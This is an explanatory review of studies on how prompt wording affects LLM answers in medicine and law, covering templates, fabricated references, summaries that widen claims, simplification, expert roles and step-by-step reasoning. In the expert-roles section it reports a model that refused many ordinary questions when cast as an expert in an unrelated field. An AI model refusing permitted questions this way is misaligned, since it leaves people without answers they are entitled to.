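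In July 2024 the researchers put 24 questions on head and neck surgery to GPT-4o, with and without the template. Three senior surgeons who didn't see the prompts scored each answer on six qualities, including accuracy and completeness, for a maximum of 30 points. The median score rose from 24 to 27.5 with the template. For a case of early throat cancer, the model listed surgery, radiotherapy and chemoradiotherapy when it didn't have the template. With the template, it weighed the reasons for each and recommended radiotherapy first.

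The surgeons did think the answers were better, but that result is almost useless as a guide to what to type. The "Seeker" part of the prompt described the reader as a surgeon with over 15 years of experience, which by itself would justify a more detailed answer. The "Register" part covered style but also asked for recent and solid evidence. The "AI Role" part made the model the world's leading expert. Any of these parts, or all of them together, could account for the improvement.

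On theoretical questions, only accuracy and the quality of the sources clearly improved, with the median score for sources rising from 2 to 4 out of 5. The demand for evidence seems to explain this, but Vaira and colleagues didn't test the parts of the prompt separately, which would have meant 96 more answers for the surgeons to mark.

Their count of fabricated references is also weaker evidence than it looks. Without the template, 19 of 109 references didn't exist (17.4%), compared with 10 of 85 (11.8%) with it. The researchers didn't test the difference, which could easily be chance with so few references. Answers written with the template also cited more journal articles, while the others cited more websites and guidelines, which are probably harder to get wrong.

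Either way, more than one reference in ten was false when the model had to name its sources itself. In Zhang and colleagues' test, where the prompt contained the guideline text, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash copied every quote accurately. Those models are much newer, which may explain part of the difference, but the result fits the general point that supplying a document is safer than asking the model to cite one.

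### Contracts and court files

In legal work, the value of a detailed prompt can depend heavily on the software around it. Klem and Al (2025), in *LLMs for LLMs*, asked Qwen-2 7B, a small open model, 41 questions about each of 510 American commercial contracts. Many contracts were too long for the model, so the researchers split them into pieces, asked each question about every piece and used a scoring method to choose among the answers.

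The basic prompt asked the model to find the part of the text that answered the question, or to reply "Does not exist". The detailed prompt explained that the text was an excerpt, added a description of the clause and required a word-for-word quote. The researchers tested both prompts with and without extra overlapping pieces of text, which keep a clause whole when a cut falls in the middle of it.

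| Share of answers scored correct | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pieces | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| With overlapping pieces | 26.8% | 51.9% |

The detailed prompt added under 4 points in one set-up and 25 in the other. Klem and Al suspect that, with the basic prompt, the model tended to find an answer in every piece, even when the clause wasn't there. Overlapping pieces would then have added more wrong answers to choose from. With the detailed prompt, they suspect, the model was more likely to report that a clause was absent, so the extra pieces could help.

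Some of the 25 points may come from the scoring. An automatic measure compared each answer with a reference passage from the contract, so a prompt requiring exact quotes produces answers in the form that scores best. Klem and Al found that these measures often disagreed with human judgement on short answers.

Larger models may gain less from extra wording. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) reports that, on patent attorney exam questions, asking models to justify each answer raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 48% to 50% and helped large models little or not at all.

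Careful definitions can also fail. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) studies contract extraction with a prompt that defines each type of clause and what doesn't count. The prompt specifies, for example, that a clause denying liability for liquidated damages (a sum fixed in advance for breach) is the opposite of a clause awarding them. The researchers still cite their results on such numeric clauses as evidence that habits from pre-training can override explicit guidance.

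Long files are harder still. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on summarising 100 civil rights cases, some with more than 500,000 tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of a word). The prompt included a checklist defining 26 items that a summary should cover where they apply, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. Even with this checklist, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, captured 55.3% of the information that the experts' summaries gave for those items, and 66.6% of what it gave was correct. The study didn't test a prompt without the checklist, so it can't show how much the checklist helped.

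Omissions were more common for details that appear rarely. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on the three settlement items. Settlement terms came up in only 8 of the 100 cases, usually near the end of the documents, whereas details such as the parties' names recur throughout. The rare item may well be the one that matters most to a lawyer.

Dou and colleagues got much better results by having models read each case in pieces and update the answer to one checklist item at a time. This raised the share of information captured by 28 points over the average of the five best models' summaries, though the comparison slightly favours the method because a list of extracted facts doesn't need to be short. The method also reduced accuracy, because a wrong value picked up early tended to remain in the final answer. For a long file, it therefore makes sense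 to ask separately for each essential item, check the answers against the documents, and then have the model write the summary. Dou and colleagues suggest extracting first and summarising afterwards as a next step, but they have not yet tested whether this improves the summaries.

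## Ask for a short or simple version without losing the limits

When a text is made shorter or simpler, the words that limit a claim, such as who took part in a study and for how long, are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) describes three ways in which such cuts widen a claim.

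A summary can leave out how many people a finding applies to. For example, "In the trial, 60% of patients improved" could become "Patients improve on the drug", which could mean some, most or all patients. Linguists call an unquantified statement about a whole category a generic. According to the conclusion of one abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the dose, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added the word "safe".

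A summary can also turn a result from one group of people into a general claim by changing the past tense to the present. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

Finally, a summary can turn a finding into a recommendation. According to one abstract, the results supported using the Mediterranean diet in people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for them.

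### What happened when the prompt asked for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The newest models dated from March 2025. One prompt just asked for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Two researchers marked whether each text contained at least one of the three kinds of broad claim, which the paper calls a generalised conclusion. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, marked 100 of them and mostly agreed.

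The accuracy prompt made the summaries broader, multiplying the odds of a generalised conclusion by about 1.9 across the models compared with the plain prompt (regression coefficient 0.640; e^0.640 ≈ 1.90). The evidence is moderate, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 3.26 and the p-value of 0.020 is only just below the 0.025 threshold that the researchers set to allow for multiple tests. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference (coefficient −0.148, p = 0.587).

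Individual models differed widely from these averages. The table covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalised conclusion. The excess is the number of the 100 summaries that contained one, minus those 20.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
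| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to improve with the accuracy prompt, by seven summaries in a hundred, which could be due to chance. The step-by-step prompt nearly doubled DeepSeek's excess and cut LLaMA's by 13, so the average showed "no significant difference" partly because opposite effects cancelled out. The average is therefore little help in choosing a prompt for one model.

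The models rarely left out a broad claim that the source had made. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o added a broad claim in 48 summaries of medical abstracts that had none, and left one out in only 3 summaries.

Some of the paper's figures sound larger than they are because they are odds ratios. For example, the paper reports that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. In the medical set, 89 of the model's 100 plain-prompt summaries contained them, compared with 20 of the abstracts, which is about four and a half times as many.

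Peters and Chin-Yee collected 400 summaries at temperature 0 and report that generalised conclusions were 76% less likely than at 0.7. This figure is also a fall in the odds, so a summary with an even chance of a generalised conclusion at 0.7 would have about a 19% chance at 0. That is still a big improvement, and larger than any of the prompts achieved. But many chat websites don't offer the setting, and the ones in the study did about as badly as models run at 0.7.

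The researchers compared three of the models' summaries of the full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise new medical research for other doctors. The specialists' summaries were about as cautious as the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the specialists' (3.06 to 7.70). This comparison used only a plain prompt and left out Claude. Specialists writing for colleagues also set a high standard, and summaries from a university press office might have been less cautious.

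### Why a request for accuracy might backfire

Nobody has tested the cause, so any explanation is conjecture. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of it more, an effect psychologists call "ironic rebound". They warn against taking the comparison with human minds too literally, and Claude's results don't fit it well.

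Training is another possible cause, because the people who rate answers during post-training may prefer confident, widely useful ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this as a reason why most newer models widened claims more than older ones. It might also explain the effect of the accuracy prompt, if asking a model to do better produces more of what the raters liked.

A request for accuracy may also fail to narrow a model's claims if its training has tied broad statements to credibility. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate degrees and two models rated one-sentence research conclusions in generic, past-tense or hedged form. ChatGPT-5 rated the credibility of generic conclusions about one point higher than laypeople did on a five-point scale. Asked for the best way to report a finding, it chose "XYZ is an effective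 treatment" 52% of the time, while 6% of the people did. Most people (64%) preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek doesn't fit the training explanation well, because it also mostly chose the cautious wording, yet an earlier version had reacted worst to the accuracy prompt.

A simpler possible explanation is length. One broad sentence is enough for a summary to be classed as generalised, so a prompt that produces longer summaries will lead to more of them being classed that way. Peters and Chin-Yee's statistical model didn't include length.

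### When a broader claim is fair

A broad claim can be correct. After dozens of trials, "Statins reduce heart attacks" is a better answer for a patient than a past-tense report of one trial. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this. They compared summaries with the source text and didn't judge whether the evidence justified a wider claim. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for, which is a good objection to some uses of the results. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, describes "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study measured how broad the claims were, not whether they were inaccurate, and the 73% comes from one model with one prompt.

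The source itself can also be too broad. Of the 100 abstracts from science journals, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion, so models had little room to make them worse. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A faithful summary of an abstract can therefore still overstate the study's findings, which is a reason to attach the full paper.

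Another problem with the score is that it is close to a count of tense changes. For the four older models, the paper breaks the changes down by type, and in every condition the number of summaries that newly generalised equals the number that moved from past to present tense. A prompt that demanded the past tense would almost automatically improve the score, even if the summary still left out the dose and the patients.

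Tense has a modest effect on how broadly readers apply a conclusion. In the 2026 survey, people and models together rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generic ones on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The change affected psychologists and biomedical researchers more than laypeople. A patient may not notice that "was effective" is narrower than "is effective", so a leaflet should say explicitly who was in the trial.

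### Checkable instructions and newer models

"Say who took part" gives the model something definite to do and the user something definite to check, unlike "Don't be inaccurate." Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers have their products ask for the past tense automatically, but they didn't test this or any instruction to keep the sample or the numbers. In the experiment on risk summaries, a more explicit prompt brought back most of the missing percentages.

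The closest thing to a follow-up on 2026 models is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026). It studied long research reports that models write from many sources, which is a harder task than summarising one abstract, and it tested instructions on questions about AI research, not medicine. For each main conclusion in a report, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. GPT-5 then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that an important qualification was missing.

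On that set of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. So newer models still have the problem seen in those of early 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summaries, but here both Claude models did worse than both GPT-5.6 models. The tasks differ too much to conclude that Claude has got worse, but advice about which model to use goes out of date quickly.

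Singha Roy and colleagues then added instructions telling two of the models to state the setting or conditions in which a result was shown, to say where sources disagreed, not to combine separate findings into a stronger one, and to avoid conclusive language without clear support. They tried these instructions with the models searching the web and with the full text of the cited documents in the prompt.

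| Share of conclusions missing an important qualification | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents, with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions alone helped Sonnet 5 but did little for Luna. Combined with the documents, they more than halved the problem for both, probably because a model can't state conditions it hasn't read. When searching, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, and both otherwise relied on search results. The documents alone sometimes fixed a claim. In one report, Luna first wrote that one of two AI models appeared stronger on standard tests. Given the documents, it wrote that this model had scored higher, but that the scores didn't establish which model was stronger because the two studies had tested differently.

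GPT-5 is an imperfect judge. It gave the same score as a human annotator for 56% of 73 conclusions and came within one point for 93%, about as close as two humans came to each other. But the annotator agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's scores of 3 or higher, so the percentages in the table are probably too high. The instructions also ask for almost exactly what GPT-5 was scoring, which slightly inflates their results. Because the researchers added all the instructions at once, we can't tell whether the request for conditions caused most of the improvement.

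Even so, this is stronger evidence for checkable instructions than any for simply asking for accuracy. However, the reports written with both documents and instructions were 30% to 40% longer than the originals.

### Asking for a shorter answer

That extra length is a problem for someone who wanted a short answer. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, reports that most models gave more false information when told to be concise. Other models marked the answers, and model judges tend to favour long ones, so the researchers checked 50 concise and 50 ordinary answers by hand. They found three marking errors in each group, which suggests that a bias towards long answers doesn't explain the result. Concise answers may contain more false information because correcting a false assumption in a question takes more words than going along with it.

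Models also differ in how much they shorten their answers when told to be brief. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction cut the typical answer of large models from 197 tokens to 78 (60%), but shortened small models' answers by only 15%. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that models' one-line summaries of papers varied widely in length and could be harder to read than the abstracts.

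A word limit is easier to check than "be brief", but it still leaves the model to decide what goes. The user can take over part of that decision by listing what must stay:

"Summarise the attached trial in no more than 120 words. Report its results in the past tense. Say who took part and for how long. For each group, give the number of people in every 100 who benefited and the number who were harmed. Don't add recommendations that the paper doesn't make."

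Nobody has tested this exact prompt. Asking who took part resembles the request for conditions in Singha Roy and colleagues' experiment, but asking for the past tense is still only a recommendation. If the list doesn't fit into 120 words, it is better to raise the word limit than to cut the list.

### Asking for easier words

Reading-level instructions usually refer to a school grade, and researchers mostly measure it with the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

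grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a reading level of about grade 8. Adding ten words of conditions to every sentence, with no harder vocabulary, raises it to about grade 12. Aiming for a low grade therefore favors dropping the phrases that limit a claim.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, asked 25 models to answer 533 patients' questions at about a grade 6 reading level, without medical jargon. Most missed the target, some by writing below it and others above it. On questions asking for advice, GPT-4o's answers averaged grade 4.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averaged grade 9.0. The researchers measured content by having another model use each answer to attempt a multiple-choice question on the same topic.

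The instruction to write simply made some models much less accurate and had no such effect on others. On advice questions, it lowered the reading level of answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, from grade 7.9 to 3.6, and accuracy fell from 85.5% to 69.8%. LLaMA 3.1 8B's accuracy went from 72.3% to 73.0%. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote at grade 3.1 and still scored 80.5%, so very simple text can still be accurate. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) describes the trade-off between readability and accuracy as persistent, which seems generally right but doesn't hold for every model.

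Making an answer simpler can remove specific information. Qiu and colleagues trained small models to write more readably, rather than only prompting them. One answer about cholesterol drugs kept statins but merged the other types, including fibrates and niacin, into one vague sentence. A patient who can't take statins would need to know about those other types.

Sometimes asking for simpler text doesn't work. Kafle (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs*, cites a study in which answers about a respiratory condition stayed at a grade 12 to 14 reading level even after a request to simplify. In *PlainMedScale* (2026), a Qwen3 model told to write in plain language mostly matched the readability scores of plain-language texts written by people. The result depends a lot on the model and the text, so it's worth running a readability formula on the output, which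 takes seconds.

Instructions to keep the limits can also make a text harder to read. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) had GPT-4o and two smaller models write 4,500 summaries of invented menstrual-health records for patients. They compared a plain prompt with one that added rules on sticking to the record and preserving uncertainty. The rules reduced the share of statements that the record didn't support from 24.2% to 18.8%, and the share of uncertain points stated as definite from 29.7% to 26.3%, but they raised the average reading grade from 8.6 to 10.6. Adding plain definitions of medical terms lowered both shares slightly further and raised the grade to 11.0.

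Those gains are small for answers that take two more years of schooling to read, and software did all the scoring, with no check by clinicians or patients. But the grade level may overstate how much harder the answers are to read. Ayadi and colleagues point out that the formula rates "ptosis", a drooping eyelid, as easier than "congratulations" because it has fewer syllables, and it doesn't account for explanations of hard words.

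Judging by the readability formula, a model may be able to keep a limit without raising the reading grade much by putting it in its own short sentence instead of attaching it to a longer one. For example, "Nobody with kidney disease took part" scores about grade 6. None of these studies tested this approach.

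## Decide whether to prescribe a role, technical wording or reasoning steps

Many prompting tutorials start with instructions such as "Act as a cardiologist" or "Think step by step". These method instructions add no information about the patient or the evidence. Some people also phrase their questions in technical vocabulary, hoping to get more expert answers. Researchers can test these techniques quite easily by giving a model questions with known answers, with and without each technique.

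### Expert roles

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested six OpenAI and Google models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One was GPQA Diamond, 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, of which people with doctorates in the subject get about 65% right. The other was 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. The models answered each question 25 times per prompt. Some prompts gave the model the role of a "world-class expert" in a field such as physics or law. Others gave it the role of a layperson, a young child, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

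On the science questions, no expert role reliably beat the plain prompt for any model, even when the expertise matched the question. On the MMLU-Pro questions, expert roles helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained 8.9 percentage points as an engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, did not improve significantly, so the gain may be specific to one model. Roles with little knowledge often lowered accuracy, and all three did so for o4-mini on the science questions. The young-child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's science score by 9.8 points, but a few odd results are expected among dozens of comparisons.

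A mismatched role can be worse than no role. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 runs per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A hospital chatbot whose system prompt makes it a cardiologist could conceivably refuse a question about a rash for the same reason.

The test has two limits. The standing instructions already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so even the plain prompt came with some flattery. Also, none of the questions was about patients.

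*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper, reports much larger gains from combining an expert role with step-by-step reasoning in 20 models, most of them small. The largest gain was 44 points, for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model that went from 23% to 67% on algebra problems. But the problems have five answer options, so 23% is close to guessing, and Qwen 2.5 14B, a model of similar size, scored 67% with no role and no steps. Something else was probably wrong with Gemma's answers to the plain prompt, perhaps a format that the scoring program could not read.

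Results on other tests were mixed. Scores on school arithmetic barely changed. On a test of common-sense knowledge, GPT-4.1's score rose from 79% to 94%, while Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 73% to 40%. Khan and colleagues also chose the role for OpenAI's larger models by trying eight roles on a smaller model with the same tests, which biases the comparison in favour of roles.

### What a role changes in medical answers

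A role can matter a lot when the answer depends on how cautious to be. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on triage, where they had to choose between home care, a routine appointment and emergency care. Giving the models a one-sentence role as an emergency doctor or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 points on cases from 1,466 emergency-department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but lowered it by about 10 points on 201 descriptions of everyday symptoms.

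The role seems to have lowered the models' threshold for sending patients to hospital more than it improved their judgement. A model that sends more people to hospital will do better on a group of patients who mostly need to be there and worse on everyone else. If so, the useful part of the role is that it tells the model the patient is in an emergency department, which a prompt can state as a fact of the case.

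Abdullahi and colleagues also described the emergency doctor as "bold" or "cautious". With HuatuoGPT-o1 72B, the cautious doctor chose emergency care more often than the bold one (72% of cases against 69%), but with two of the other models, the bold doctor chose it more often. Adjectives are therefore an unreliable way to control risk. An instruction such as "If you can't decide between two levels of urgency, choose the higher" at least makes clear which mistake is worse, though they didn't test one like it.

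In open-ended answers, roles seem to add depth but reduce clarity. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 questions in medicine, law, finance and three other fields to GPT-4o mini. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked the answers out of 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. Compared with no role, a role chosen to fit the question raised the depth-of-expertise score from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed (4.05 without a role, 4.01 with one). With a role, the average of all the scores rose from 4.39 to 4.46 for medical questions, but for legal questions the answers without a role scored best.

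The researchers wrote the roles to encourage professional terminology, so the loss of clarity is not surprising. The role prompts also produced longer answers, which model judges tend to favour, so length may explain part of the gain in depth. Even so, the trade-off between depth and clarity makes sense. A specialist role may suit a note to a colleague, but in a leaflet for patients it works against the request for plain language.

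### Technical vocabulary

*Prompt Engineering* (Schreiter, 2024), a master's thesis, tested whether more specific words in a question improve answers. A program replaced some or all of the suitable nouns or verbs in science, medicine, law and school mathematics questions with related words that were either more specific, such as "poodle" for "dog", or less specific. It scored each word's specificity by its position in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Four models, the newest from 2024, answered the original and altered questions.

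Schreiter calculated 24 correlations between specificity and accuracy, one for each combination of model, test and part of speech. Only five were statistically significant, and in all five, accuracy fell as the words became more specific. Four of the five involved verbs, and three of those were in the mathematics problems. Each correlation uses only ten data points, and about one of the 24 would reach significance by chance, so the safest conclusion is that specific vocabulary didn't help.

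The thesis also reports that models did best within a middle range of specificity, and recommends aiming for that range. The evidence for this is weak because Schreiter counted the correct answers at each level of specificity without dividing by the number of questions at that level. If most questions use moderately specific words, most correct answers will fall in the middle range, whatever effect specificity has.

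The replacements could also change a question's meaning, for example by turning a question about dogs into one about poodles. The model that identified each word's sense was right only 79% of the time in a check, so some of the lost accuracy may come from wrong words rather than more specific ones.

Schreiter gives a good example of why precision matters in medicine, the difference between "infection" and "sepsis", a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a doctor knows the patient has sepsis, writing "sepsis" is worthwhile mainly because it adds a fact about the patient, rather than because the word is technical. A patient who guesses at the technical term may add a false fact, and would do better to describe the fever and confusion in ordinary words.

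### The DETAIL study

*DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) varied the detail of whole prompts. GPT-4 wrote 30 detailed reasoning tasks, six in each of five categories, then rewrote each in a moderately detailed and a vague version. GPT-4 and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, answered all three versions.

| Share of answers correct | Vague | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 70% | 83% |
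| o3-mini | 34% | 51% | 68% |
| Mathematical problems | 45% | 69% | 92% |
| Logic puzzles | 50% | 66% | 86% |
| Understanding code | 48% | 62% | 77% |
| Common-sense inference | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| Decision-making | 52% | 55% | 54% |

Kim concludes that detail helps smaller models and procedural tasks most. The gains are large, but each category had only six tasks, so the 47-point gain in mathematics amounts to about three more problems solved. No person checked the tasks, and GPT-3.5 marked the answers.

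A bigger problem is that Kim made the vague versions by telling GPT-4 to keep the core question but remove "guidance and constraints". In a mathematical problem, a constraint may be a number needed to solve it. Some of the gain from "detail" could therefore come from restoring missing facts, which doesn't show whether prescribing a method helps. Questions about ethics or priorities contain fewer such facts, which may be why detail made almost no difference there.

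The comparison between the two models is also shaky. Kim wrongly describes o3-mini as a variant of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI designed the model to be strong at the kind of mathematics and coding in this test. Its low scores on the vague prompts are therefore odd, and they are poor evidence about small models in general.

### "Think step by step"

Before reasoning models, asking for steps was one of the best-supported prompting techniques. A model that writes out its working can use each line to produce the next, which helps with problems too long to solve in one step. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, an earlier report in the Wharton series, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this benefit remained. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly without any thinking, using the same 198 science questions, again with 25 runs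 each.

The instruction to think generally raised the standard models' average accuracy, by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 4.4-point gain for GPT-4o mini could be due to chance. The reasoning models' accuracy changed very little, with o3-mini gaining 2.9 points, o4-mini gaining 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash losing 3.3. Their answers took 20% to 80% longer.

Even the gains for standard models are larger than an ordinary user would see, because the comparison prompt forbade reasoning. Meincke and colleagues also found that many recent models reason without being asked, and that asking them to do so made little difference. It may be more useful to avoid instructions such as "Just give me the answer", which can stop a standard model from reasoning when it otherwise would.

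Meincke and colleagues also counted how many questions each model got right in all 25 runs. Step-by-step prompting generally raised average scores, but by this stricter measure it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 17.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 13.1. Written reasoning varies from run to run and can occasionally lead a model to miss an easy question that it would normally get right. For a dose or a triage decision, that inconsistency may matter more than a slightly better average.

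### Reasoning steps on medical questions

*MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 625 difficult diagnostic cases, mostly from medical journals, each with the patient's history and, on average, nearly three images. Each model listed ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The researchers then told six standard models to reason step by step before giving a diagnosis. The table shows how often the main diagnosis was among a model's first five suggestions.

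| Model | Plain prompt | With reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20.2% | 11.8% |
| Lingshu 32B | 33.6% | 35.7% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 38.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 38.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 51.1% |

Five of the six models improved, but four of them by only about 2 points or less. Across three wordings of the same plain prompt, tested on 60 of the cases, scores varied by up to about 3 points. So only LLaMA's gain and the smallest model's loss are clearly larger than the effect of rephrasing.

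Wei and colleagues also tested a hint on 180 cases of rare disease, telling the models that the case was a rare condition. Claude Sonnet 4 improved most, from 52.2% to 58.9%, or about 12 more cases. The other large models gained 1 to 5 points, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost about 1. Unlike a role or a request for steps, the hint gives information about the case, and it was always true. A doctor with an undiagnosed patient doesn't know whether the disease is rare. The researchers didn't test the hint on common diseases, where it could easily push a model towards rare diagnoses. Asking for a list that includes rare causes worth excluding would be safer, though this is also untested.

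Asking models to reason step by step seems to make them worse at reading medical records. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models in nine languages on 87 tasks, such as classifying notes, extracting information and answering questions about records. Asking for steps lowered the average scores of 82 models, including GPT-4o, which lost 3.5 points, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which lost 2.1. The other 13 models gained at most 2.2 points. The researchers retested four models with differently worded prompts, and scores fell each time.

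Longer reasoning was associated with larger losses, and reasoning that stayed close to the medical terms in the record was associated with smaller ones. This makes sense for tasks where the text already contains the answer, because a model that writes three paragraphs about a discharge letter has more chances to depart from what the letter says.

MedGemma 4B, a small Google model trained for medicine, also did worse on exam questions when it reasoned step by step. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), it got 47.6% of 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams right when it answered directly and 41.9% when it reasoned first. In one case it recognised pesticide poisoning and correctly named atropine as the antidote, then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. Adding three worked examples to the direct prompt lowered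 accuracy even more, to 35.7%, and made the model favour some answer letters over others.

Part of MedGemma's loss may come from the set-up. Sadanandan and Behzadan stopped every answer at 256 tokens, or about 190 words, and counted as wrong any answer their program couldn't read. A model that was still reasoning when it was cut off would have scored zero on that question. In *To Reason or Not to* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did best on medical questions with about 200 to 300 words of reasoning, which is more than the cap allowed. Its accuracy fell when the researchers asked for more.

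Zhan and colleagues also had two small models decide whether each question needed reasoning. This took 13% to 45% less time than always reasoning, and accuracy mostly stayed within a few points. They didn't report how the models did without reasoning, so we can't tell from their results whether the reasoning was worth the extra time.

Steps may still help in ways that these accuracy scores miss. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) reports that step-by-step prompts significantly reduced fabrication in cases where it depended on the prompt. The models tested included GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, which are now old. Written steps also give a clinician something to check. But as Wu and colleagues warn, the steps may not be how the model reached its answer, so a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right.

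### Which models benefit

One explanation for these results is that a method instruction supplies a procedure. It would therefore help a model that wouldn't otherwise work through the problem, but not one already trained to do so. This fits the Wharton result for reasoning models well. It also predicts that the weakest models should gain most, but reasoning steps hurt the weakest model in Wei and colleagues' test and hurt weaker models more than stronger ones in Wu and colleagues' test.

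Assigning a role has similarly mixed effects. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an expert role raised the score of Qwen3 32B on a broad knowledge test from 83.4% to 85.2%, but the much smaller Qwen3 4B fell from 75.6% to 75.4%, and Llama 3 8B fell from 53.9% to 52.4%. Zhuang and colleagues then gave Qwen3 4B longer descriptions of the expert in seven subjects where the role had lowered its score. Its loss in anatomy shrank from 9% to 4%. In human ageing, a moderately detailed description removed the loss, but a more detailed one brought most of it back.

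The explanation works better if we add that the model must already be able to reason well. "Think step by step" asks a model to reason but doesn't teach it how, so a weak model writes poor steps and then follows them, as MedGemma did with the poisoning case. The gains should be largest for models that can reason well but don't usually do so unless asked. LLaMA 4 Maverick may be one of these, though one test of one model is weak evidence. The task must also require reasoning, which would explain why even strong models lost accuracy on medical records.

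Roles probably need a separate explanation, because an expert title gives the model little procedure to follow. The gain for Qwen3 32B is under 2 points, and the Wharton researchers found no reliable effect in models at least as capable. For a clinician, a role is unlikely to make much difference, except where it changes the tone or the threshold for urgent care.

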